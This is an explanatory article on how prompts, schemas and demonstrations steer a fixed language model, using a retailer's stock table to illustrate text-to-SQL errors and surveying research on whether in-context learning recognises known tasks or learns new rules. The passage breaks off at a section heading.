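# Steering a fixed language model with documents, schemas and examples, and where this fails for database questions

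## How text in the prompt steers a fixed model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the program again. Repeating these steps produces translations, answers to questions and working computer code.

The model's probabilities for the next word depend on its weights and its context, written P(next word | context; weights). The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the user's question. People can change the model's behaviour by changing either one. Changing the weights through further training is called fine-tuning. A fixed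 model's weights don't change while it is in use, so people can steer it only through the context.

### From fine-tuning to in-context learning

Fine-tuning was for some years the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples in the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. To get a translation, they wrote a few English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence without a translation. The most probable continuation was a French sentence. Each example, an input with its output, is called a demonstration. The researchers usually supplied 10 to 100 demonstrations, because about that many fitted into GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens.

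With the same weights throughout, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many (the "few-shot" set-up). The gains were uneven, and GPT-3 still did poorly with demonstrations on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. But the benefit of demonstrations often grew with model size, which suggested that larger models make better use of the prompt.

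Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The term now covers any change that material in the context makes to how a fixed model does a task, even if that material includes no demonstrations. Brown and colleagues used "learning" loosely, leaving open in a footnote whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

### A question about stock

Whether a task is new or familiar matters a good deal when it involves a particular organisation's data. A database stores facts in tables, and its schema formally describes the tables' names, their columns, each column's data type and the links between tables. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query.

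Take a retailer with two stores and a table named `stock`:

| store | day | units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 June | 100 |
| A | 2 June | 90 |
| A | 3 June | 80 |
| B | 1 June | 50 |
| B | 2 June | 50 |
| B | 3 June | 40 |

A manager asks how many units are in stock. A model that has read only the schema (a table `stock` with the columns `store`, `day` and `units`) may well write this:

```
SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock;
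```

The query adds up all six numbers and returns 410. The right answer is 120. Each row records what stood on a store's shelves at the end of one day, so a box that sat there for three days enters the sum three times. The correct query keeps only the latest day, 80 plus 40:

```
SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock
WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM stock);
```

The first query is valid SQL that runs and returns a plausible number, and nothing in the schema reveals the mistake. If the three columns recorded units *sold* each day, they could have the same names and types, and adding up every row would be correct. Choosing between 410 and 120 therefore requires knowing how this retailer keeps its records. A schema-dependent task is one where the right answer depends on what the parts of a particular schema mean.

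*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same point as a formula: Y = f(Q, D, K | θ). The query Y depends on the question Q, the database D, external knowledge K and the model's weights θ. For the stock table, Q and D are not enough to determine the answer without K. With a fixed model, θ is constant, so K is the part a person can still change.

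### What a person can supply

Several kinds of text could supply the missing fact. A written rule states it: "`units` is an end-of-day count; never add it across days." A demonstration shows it by pairing an earlier question about stock levels with its correct query. A document such as the retailer's stock manual contains it among much other material. The schema can also include it if someone has added a comment to the column.

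The prompt can also include live query results, which are the rows returned when the model first runs a small query. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about late orders from California, where the model can learn from the data that the state is stored as "CA" and that an order is late when its shipping date falls after its required date. The stock table would be a harder case for this method, since 100, 90, 80 could equally be daily sales or the stock left each day. People can paste all this material in by hand, or software can fetch it by searching a collection (retrieval) or querying the data source directly (through a connector).

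Supplying such text is a form of supervision, because a person states or shows the right behaviour and the model's output changes accordingly. In machine learning, the word usually refers to labelled examples that adjust a model's weights. Fine-tuning spreads a correction over a great many weights that nobody can read, whereas a correction in a prompt is a sentence that someone can change the same afternoon if the retailer starts counting stock weekly.

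In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) built a text-to-SQL system around this contrast. It leaves the model fixed and keeps a store of short written hints. They want written hints because "users can audit, revise, and extend them directly". The hints also remain usable when a company changes models, whereas fine-tuned weights do not. However, the context has to be supplied each time, and it takes up room. A person who reads the rule about `units` also knows what the model was told but still has to find out whether the model will apply it.

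### How a query goes wrong

Errors in text-to-SQL differ in how easily anyone notices them, and the stock table can show the main types.

A syntax error breaks the rules of the language. If the model writes `FORM stock` instead of `FROM stock`, the database returns an error message and no result. Real cases are often subtler, because each database product has its own dialect of SQL. Snowflake, a cloud database, converts unquoted names to capitals. Chen and colleagues point out that a query with an unquoted lower-case column name therefore fails there, though it would run elsewhere.

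Schema linking is the step of matching the words of a question to the tables and columns they refer to, and a schema-linking error is a wrong match. Whether the error makes the query fail depends on whether the wrong column happens to exist. A query for `SUM(quantity)` fails because the table has no column of that name. But if the retailer also keeps a table of deliveries with its own `units` column, a query that mistakenly adds up that column runs and returns the number of units delivered. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It calls an invented name a hallucination and reserves "schema linking" for errors in which the query uses the wrong tables and columns or omits necessary ones.

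A semantic error is a query that runs without an error message but answers a different question from the one asked. The 410 query is a semantic error because it lacks a condition on the day, although it uses the right table and column. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the top product and wants to see every product tied for first place, but the model writes a query that returns exactly one row. To catch an error like this, someone has to know the right answer already or know what the data mean.

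### Scoring and test sets

Researchers mostly score text-to-SQL by execution accuracy. For each test question an expert has written a reference query. The evaluation runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which they match:

EX = (questions where the two results are identical) / (all questions)

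This gives credit for a correct query that is written differently from the reference, but it can also give credit for a wrong one. If the `stock` table held only the rows for 1 June, both queries above would return 150, and the faulty one would pass. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warned of such false positives in *Spider*. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), describes a stricter variant that runs each query on several databases with the same schema but different data, and accepts it only if its result matches the reference result on all of them.

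Spider, by Yu and colleagues, is one of three test sets that come up repeatedly. It has 10,181 questions on 200 databases from 138 subject areas, and tests models on databases absent from the training data. It replaces abbreviated column names with plain words and leaves out questions that need knowledge from outside the database. By design, this removes most traps like the one in the stock table.

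BIRD, from Li and colleagues, restores some of that difficulty with 12,751 questions on 95 larger and messier databases. Many questions come with a written hint, for instance that "center" in a basketball database means `pos = C`. Humans score 92.96% on BIRD, and the best published system result that Dave and colleagues found is 81.67%.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 632 problems on company-scale data. Its databases average around 800 columns, against 54 in BIRD, and it includes several SQL dialects and documentation that the model may have to consult. Scores have risen very fast. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions that all run on Snowflake, the best system in the original paper answered 23.77% correctly. The top entry on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site has since reached 90.31. Mistakes in the test sets limit what any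 of these scores can show.

### How common each error is

Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, made the most detailed count of errors. They ran four text-to-SQL systems on Spider and BIRD, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o as the fixed model, and spent about 840 person-hours classifying 4,602 queries that the tests had marked wrong. All four systems already put the schema and other helpful material into the prompt, so the errors are those that remained *after* the model had received context. The researchers set aside the cases where the question or the reference answer was at fault. That left 3,655 errors, with some queries containing more than one:

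| Category | What is wrong with the query | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | It breaks the rules of SQL | 73 | 2.0% |
| Schema | It refers to tables or columns incorrectly, so the database cannot resolve the names | 316 | 8.6% |
| Logic | It is faulty on its face, e.g. it tests a whole list as if it were one value | 75 | 2.1% |
| Convention | It conflicts with how the data are stored, e.g. it looks for "legal" where the column has "Legal" | 485 | 13.3% |
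| Semantic | It is valid but does not fit the question | 1,129 | 30.9% |
| Other | It needs a complete rewrite, or the fault is a rare one | 1,577 | 43.1% |

Only syntax and schema errors, which together make up 10.6% of the total, stop a query from running. Queries with other errors return a result, though it is sometimes an empty table. Semantic errors are the largest category with a clear diagnosis, and they make up a larger share of errors on BIRD, the harder test (36.1%), than on Spider (17.7%). The 410 query would fall under what Shen and colleagues call an improper condition, which accounts for 236 of the 1,129.

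The table's "schema" row is narrower than schema linking, because Shen and colleagues count choosing the wrong table as a semantic error. Moving those 276 errors to the schema row would put schema linking at 16.2% and semantic errors at 23.3%. The large "other" row also leaves a gap, since many of its queries presumably result from misreading the question or the data too, only more thoroughly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models by now, and stronger ones make fewer errors of nearly every kind, but some kinds decline faster than others. When Shen and colleagues switched one system, MAC-SQL, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on BIRD, the errors that stop a query from running, which are easy to notice, fell from 96 to 17, while semantic errors fell from 304 to 156.

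Later studies categorize the failures differently but find much the same difficulty. Tian and Zhang used GPT-4o to sort the failures of six models on BIRD by cause: 41.3% came from misreading the database, 24.8% from misreading the question and 33.9% from writing a faulty query after a correct reading. GPT-4o's labels matched a human check in 88 of 100 cases. On Spider 2.0, Lei and colleagues examined a random sample of 300 examples and attributed 27.6% of the errors to schema linking and 35.5% to faulty data analysis, such as grouping trips by number when the question asked for duration.

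In a pilot study on BIRD, Jian and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, look up the schema for itself, then added checks one at a time. With no checks, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of the failures. This share fell to 14.2% when the model had to run a draft query before submitting it, and to 2.8% when it also had to commit to a list of verified tables and columns before writing any SQL. As the share fell, the number of semantic errors rose from 268 to 330.

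## The view that examples only point to a task the model already knows

Context removes some errors from database queries more easily than others. One explanation is that a prompt adds little to what a fixed model can do and mostly selects among abilities it already has. Training text contains many translations, film reviews and SQL queries, so a model trained on it can already translate, judge a review and write SQL. The examples in the prompt then only have to show which task the user wants. Researchers call this task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which a model learns a rule it did not already have.

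If this view is right, a demonstration with a wrong answer should help nearly as much as a correct one, because it still shows the model what kind of task to do.

### Demonstrations with wrong answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3. They ran each model in two ways and counted the results as twelve models. The "direct" method chooses the label that is most probable given the text, and the "channel" method chooses the label that makes the text most probable. They used 16 classification datasets (for instance, labelling a sentence of financial news as positive, neutral or negative) and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the 26.

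Each prompt contained either no demonstrations, 16 with correct labels, or 16 with labels drawn at random from the task's own list. Correctly labeled demonstrations generally did much better than none, and randomly labeled ones did almost as well. Nearly all the models lost 0 to 5 points when random labels replaced correct ones, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL, a model with extra training in using demonstrations, lost less than one point.

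Random labels are a fairly mild test, because when there are two possible labels, about half will be right by chance. So Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which *every* label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

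The researchers removed one feature at a time to find out what the demonstrations contributed. In the example below, the correct label is "neutral".

| Demonstrations | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the task, random labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → negative | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Unrelated text, random labels | "Many accompanying marketing claims of cannabis products are often well-meaning." → negative | A further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
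| Text from the task, random English words as labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → wave | A further 5 to 16 points lower for direct models, 0 to 2 for channel models |
| Text without labels, or labels without text | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The demonstrations helped by showing the available labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of a text followed by a label. The layout mattered so much that one version of MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit in classification when its demonstrations were random news sentences with random labels, as long as a label followed each sentence. Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

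This result has limitations. Several of the direct models scored close to chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much further. The largest exception to the averages was GPT-J, which lost nearly 14 points on the financial news sentences. All the models date from 2021 or earlier.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) examines this question in audio-language models, which take sound as input. The models largely failed to infer a task from demonstrations when the prompt contained no text describing it. For most tasks and models, adding more demonstrations did not restore the scores reached with some text cues.

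### Choosing a task by weighing the evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a mathematical account of how a prompt could select a task. Training documents tend to keep to one pattern. A biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which pattern the document follows. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model uses the same skill to infer that the task is to give nationalities, and "Polish" becomes the most probable continuation.

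With a finite list of tasks, the account comes down to this formula:

P(output | prompt) = sum over all tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The prediction is an average over the tasks the model knows, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to P(task) × P(prompt | task), the model's prior for the task multiplied by how well the task fits the prompt.

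Suppose a model knows two ways to answer questions about `units` in the stock table. The usual one adds up every row and the unusual one keeps only the latest day, with prior odds of 999 to 1 against the unusual one. Each demonstration pairs a question about stock levels with a latest-day query. Such a query has a probability of 0.9 under the unusual task and 0.1 under the usual one, so it is nine times likelier under the unusual task. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds by nine, and after n demonstrations the odds in favour of the unusual task are 9ⁿ to 999:

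| Demonstrations | Odds for the unusual task | Its probability | Chance that the next query keeps only the latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 729 to 999 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 999 | 87% | 79% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% | 89% |

The last column applies the averaging formula, which after three demonstrations gives 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.1, or about 0.44. At that point the unusual task is still slightly less likely than the alternative, but after a fourth demonstration it is much more likely. Someone who stopped after two would wrongly conclude that demonstrations don't work here.

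The demonstrations also have to include questions whose correct query differs between the two tasks. A question about store A's stock on 2 June has the same correct query under both readings, so even a hundred such examples would leave the odds unchanged.

The same arithmetic partly explains the random-label result. Suppose a task has two labels, and each correct label favours the ordinary task over the same task with its labels swapped by nine to one, while each wrong label favours the swapped task by as much. Eight correct labels and eight wrong ones cancel out, leaving only the prior. But sixteen wrong labels would outweigh even a prior of 999 to 1, and in Min and colleagues' tests most of the benefit of the examples usually remained when every label was wrong. For the ordinary task to stay ahead with that prior, each wrong label could favour the swapped task by no more than about 1.5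 to 1. Either the models drew very weak evidence from the labels or they were not weighing evidence in this way. Small models in particular tend to keep to the ordinary labels when demonstrations reverse them, a failure that *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents, in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from step to step. As the number of demonstrations grows, the intended task outweighs all the others, provided that each demonstration adds more evidence about the task than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations obscure. Ordinary biographies, for example, rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The evidence comes from the inputs as well as the answers, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that the kind of text matters.

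Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about 10 million tokens of such documents, generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training documents followed only one pattern or when the prompts followed patterns absent from training. The second failure follows from the formula, since a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however well it fits the prompt. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model that has learned general operations such as copying and reordering might still handle a new combination of familiar parts.

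This account is still widely used, but it is much harder to test outside the laboratory because nobody can list the tasks that a large commercial model has learned. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models, treating tasks as concepts that a model acquires in training and a prompt evokes. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes reading a story as the same kind of re-weighting. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models "generally violate Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs in context". The formula is probably a better guide to which way a demonstration pushes a model than to how many demonstrations a prompt needs.

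### Signs of a selected task inside the model

If demonstrations select a task, the selection should be detectable in the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector (a long list of numbers). With an open model, researchers can copy a vector from one run into another and see how the answer changes.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer and pasted it into a run with a new query, "Corn →", and no demonstrations. Across 18 tasks, including translation, capital cities and plurals, this preserved 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. Without the pasted vector, the models reached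 only 10 to 20%.

The pasted vector could even override demonstrations in the prompt. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from a different prompt that showed how to pick the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by studying attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct demonstrations. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A small set of heads produced most of the effect. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the "function vector" for the task.

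The researchers added this vector to prompts without demonstrations, using only questions the model could answer with ten demonstrations. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. With the English-to-French vector added, GPT-J continued the phrase 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Todd and colleagues interpret the vector as a trigger for a procedure the model carries out elsewhere, which closely matches the pointing view.

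Even so, the tasks in both studies were simple and mostly familiar. A vector that encoded a newly learned rule could pass the same tests, so the vectors show that a model condenses its demonstrations, but not whether the result points to a task it already knew. Adding and subtracting vectors to build new tasks gave mixed results. In GPT-J, a combined vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list" reached 60% accuracy, against 32% with ten demonstrations, but a similar combination for opposites reached only 7%, against 25%.

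Later work complicates this view. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, and describes the mechanism as still poorly understood. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that both kinds of vector tend to be active only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that the function-vector method did not work on Google's Gemma 3 models. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some of the heads that respond to the task push the model away from the correct answer.

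### Solving first and naming afterwards

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, offer a different explanation of how a model can handle odd labels. They suggest that the model first computes the answer in a form that does not depend on the labels (inference), and that later layers then translate it into whatever labels the demonstrations use (verbalization).

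The researchers tested this by combining two runs. In the first, the labels were "true" and "false", and the model was about to answer "true". In the second, "cat" replaced "true" and "dog" replaced "false", and the model was about to answer "dog" to a different test question. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second at the same layer. If the proposal is right, the second run should now produce "cat", because the choice of answer comes from the first run and the labels come from the second.

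In the 7-billion-weight version of Gemma, swapping at layers 18 to 20 produced this result in at least 70% of cases in nearly all settings. The model still mostly answered "dog" after a swap at an earlier layer, and increasingly answered "true" after a later one. Larger models and other tasks showed a similar pattern.

Tao and colleagues gave the two runs different tasks to check whether the pasted vector might have carried the test question itself, leaving the second run to solve it afresh. The results mostly supported them, though less consistently. They studied only classification and generally excluded cases where the model scored below 70%. They could not say what the model computes during the inference stage.

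Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how much the meaning of the labels matters in three open models with three to four billion weights. Their prompts labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", and half the prompts swapped the two labels. By comparing the halves, they divided the model's preference for the right label into a part that followed the demonstrations and a part that followed the ordinary meaning of the words. On a logarithmic scale, the first part came to 2.7 to 2.9 and the second to 2.2 to 2.7. The two parts add up to a strong preference when the labels are normal, but nearly cancel when the labels are swapped, leaving the model close to undecided. The part that followed the words' meaning also ran through different components from those that read the demonstrations.

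### What the view predicts for schemas

Current models can already write SQL, so on the pointing view a few example queries should easily set the form of a query, such as the dialect, the quotation marks around column names or the date format. Column names, like other labels, have ordinary meanings, and an unfamiliar meaning should be much harder to convey. Min and colleagues expected the same of written instructions, which on their hypothesis "prompt the model to recover the capacity it already has" without teaching it what a new task means. In a reply to reviewers, they suggested that people whose problem lies outside the training data may want to collect labelled data and fine-tune a model.

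It is unclear which side of this line the stock table falls on. Keeping only the latest day is a standard way to query stock records, so a model has probably learned the method but gives it too little weight, and a few demonstrations may be enough. But suppose the retailer marks goods reserved for staff with the code 7, and managers exclude these goods from "stock" only on Fridays. That convention is very unlikely to appear in any training text, so the strict version of the view implies that no prompt could teach it. Yet filtering by a code and checking the day of the week are both familiar operations, so a prompt could teach the convention if Xie and colleagues' suggestion about new combinations is right. The disagreement is therefore about whether a prompt can attach known operations to a name in a way that was absent from the model's training text.

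Shen and colleagues found that most of the errors that remained after models were given the schema were in queries that ran. This fits the prediction but does not confirm it, because the prompts may never have stated the missing meanings.

In a closer test, from political science, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, asked models to sort texts into categories using written definitions, then paired each category name with another category's definition. On news reports of protests, a small open model, Mistral-7B, followed the new definitions for 10.8% of the texts and kept to the original categories for 55.8%. The model mostly followed the names rather than the written definitions, as the pointing view would predict.

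Mishra and colleagues added 8 to 20 similar texts to each prompt as demonstrations. When these texts kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 out of 1 against the new definitions. When they were relabelled to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Unlike random labels, the new labels contained a rule that the model could follow, and its answers changed accordingly. This is hard to explain if demonstrations only point to tasks the model already knows.

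However, the model may not be learning a rule from the examples. In tests with the original labels, choosing the most common label among the retrieved demonstrations, without any language model, recovered 74 to 93% of the benefit of adding those demonstrations on two of the three datasets. The model may likewise have been copying labels from the texts most similar to the new one. Such copying would help little with a database question unlike any of the stored examples.

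## The view that models learn new rules from the prompt

Several researchers have responded to Min and colleagues' result with random labels by arguing that capable models do learn from demonstrations how inputs and outputs are linked. If so, examples could teach a model a retailer's private convention even if nothing like it appears in the training text.

### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reran the test on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights). They varied the share of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the scores:

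accuracy = a + b × (share of correct labels)

The slope b measures how much the labels matter. It averaged 0.309, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower the score by about 31 percentage points. Across datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a collection of hate speech.

Averaging over datasets hides this spread, and Yoo and colleagues found other reasons why labels had seemed unimportant. The "channel" method, which Min and colleagues used in half of their set-ups, is less sensitive to labels than the direct method. Sensitivity was also low on tasks where the model barely beat chance. However, part of the hate-speech effect was an artefact. One label is much more common than the other in that dataset, so corrupting labels also changes how often each appears. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in such datasets, the average slope was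 still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels lowered scores significantly on almost all datasets when the demonstrations were the stored examples most similar to the test question. Text-to-SQL systems that retrieve past queries often choose them by similarity too, so a wrong stored query could do more harm than Min and colleagues' averages suggest.

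### Reversed and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used labels that, unlike random ones, contained a rule to learn. They tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google, usually with 16 demonstrations per label.

One experiment swapped the two labels in the demonstrations, so that good film reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that still used the ordinary labels would keep its usual score, and one that used the swapped labels would fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so Google's PaLM models are better evidence that size matters, because they share their training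 data and differ only in size. Their scores fell as low as 31%.

Another experiment used the labels "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but did much better with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning new labels but worse at overriding the labels' usual meanings. It raised the smallest model's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, but no tuned PaLM model fell below chance when the labels were reversed. text-davinci-002, which also belongs to a family trained to follow instructions, is an exception to this pattern.

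Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used similar changes to separate task recognition from task learning. By their definition, a model that only recognises the task would give the same answers if the labels were shuffled among the demonstrations. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets:

| Prompt | Example | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
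| Gold | "A great film" → positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "A great film" → negative (drawn at random) | Recognition only |
| Abstract | "A great film" → 1 (numbers assigned afresh for each test question, no task description) | Learning |

With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, by about 10 points for a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights and eight demonstrations. These scores barely rose with larger models or more demonstrations, while scores with abstract labels rose with both. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did clearly better on abstract labels than on random ones and sometimes came close to their scores with gold labels. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

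These curves largely explain the original disagreement. Most of Min and colleagues' models had 13 billion weights or fewer and were given 16 demonstrations, and in that range performance comes mostly from recognition.

### A task that no training text contains

Even the abstract prompts used familiar tasks, so a model might infer that "1" stands for "positive" and then rely on what it learned about film reviews in training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore used a task built from private messages between two of the researchers, in which the model had to identify who wrote each message. The messages had never been public, so the model could learn each person's style only from the prompt. All but one of the models tested beat chance, and larger models did better.

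Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test on nine datasets, using open models of 7 to 70 billion weights and every number of demonstrations that fit in the context. They measured the probability a model assigned to the right label as well as its accuracy, because that probability can fall a lot without changing the model's answer. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse, and they did so on all nine datasets for the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B.

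The same experiments also showed limits to this learning. With reversed labels, the models learned to give the reversed answers more often than chance, including small models that should ignore the reversal according to Wei and colleagues. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and beyond some point adding demonstrations stopped narrowing the gap. An instruction explaining the reversal helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. The models learned meaningless labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than reversed ones.

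When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples, the models also tended to follow whichever kind came last. If a retailer changes how it counts stock and leaves old queries in the prompt, the order of the old and new examples could affect the answer.

### How a fixed model could learn

A fixed model has no obvious place to keep a newly learned rule. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of a model can compute the answer a small learner would give after training on the examples in the prompt.

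Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a number x with the rule y = wx, where w is unknown. A standard way to find w is gradient descent: measure the error on the examples, then move w a little in the direction that reduces it. With examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, half the sum of the squared errors is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope with respect to w is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. Gradient descent moves w against this slope by a step size η:

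change in w = −η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

If w starts at zero, it becomes η Σ yᵢ·xᵢ after one step. The prediction for a new input x_new is then

prediction = η Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_new)

An attention layer does a similar sum. It gives each earlier token a key and a value, and the current token a query. It multiplies the query by each key to see how well they match, then adds up the values in proportion to the matches. Ordinary attention first converts the matches into positive weights that sum to one, but linear attention skips this step:

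output = c Σ valueᵢ·(keyᵢ·query)

The two formulas are identical if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs, the query is the new input and the constant c is the step size η.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for the new input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer never computes w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, weights the example outputs by these products, and gets 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. If the examples change to (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer with the same weights returns 15, which is correct for the rule y = 5x.

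The step size of 0.2 happens to be ideal for these inputs. With 0.1, one step gives 3 and a second gives 4.5, so a model would need several layers to get close to 6. (von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so their equivalent of 0.2 with two examples is 0.4.)

They then trained single linear attention layers on randomly generated problems of this type, with ten input numbers per example. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the derivation after a correction for scale. Deeper models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and closely matched an improved form of it. Models with ordinary attention matched gradient descent less closely.

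### Do large language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. The small models were trained only on regression problems, which in effect taught them to do regression from examples. Some weights can carry out gradient descent, but that does not show that ordinary training produces them.

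They looked for signs of the mechanism in LLaMA-7B, an open language model. The derivation requires some weight matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. It also requires a step size that depends on the number of examples, and doesn't explain how the model would set it. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order (the sum above is 6 either way), but LLaMA's predictions changed when they reordered eight demonstrations. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

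This is a strong objection to gradient descent as the mechanism, but a model could learn from examples by some other method. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of inputs and outputs, written as text, to general-purpose models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4. Nobody had trained these models specifically for regression, yet their predictions rivalled those of standard statistical methods on linear and non-linear problems.

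Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could get such results by copying the output of the most similar example. Such copying could also explain the results of Mishra and colleagues' experiment with relabelled texts. Akata and colleagues gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from randomly generated functions with one to four inputs, then asked for the value at a new point. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest point. With enough examples, they often approached the errors of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was given the type of function in advance.

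The models' predictions fitted jagged functions better than smooth ones, although Akata and colleagues found that part of this difference came from how they measured it. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted this bias. At least where the answers are numbers, the models therefore seem to learn from the examples while starting with a bias toward some kinds of function.

### Learning a language from a book

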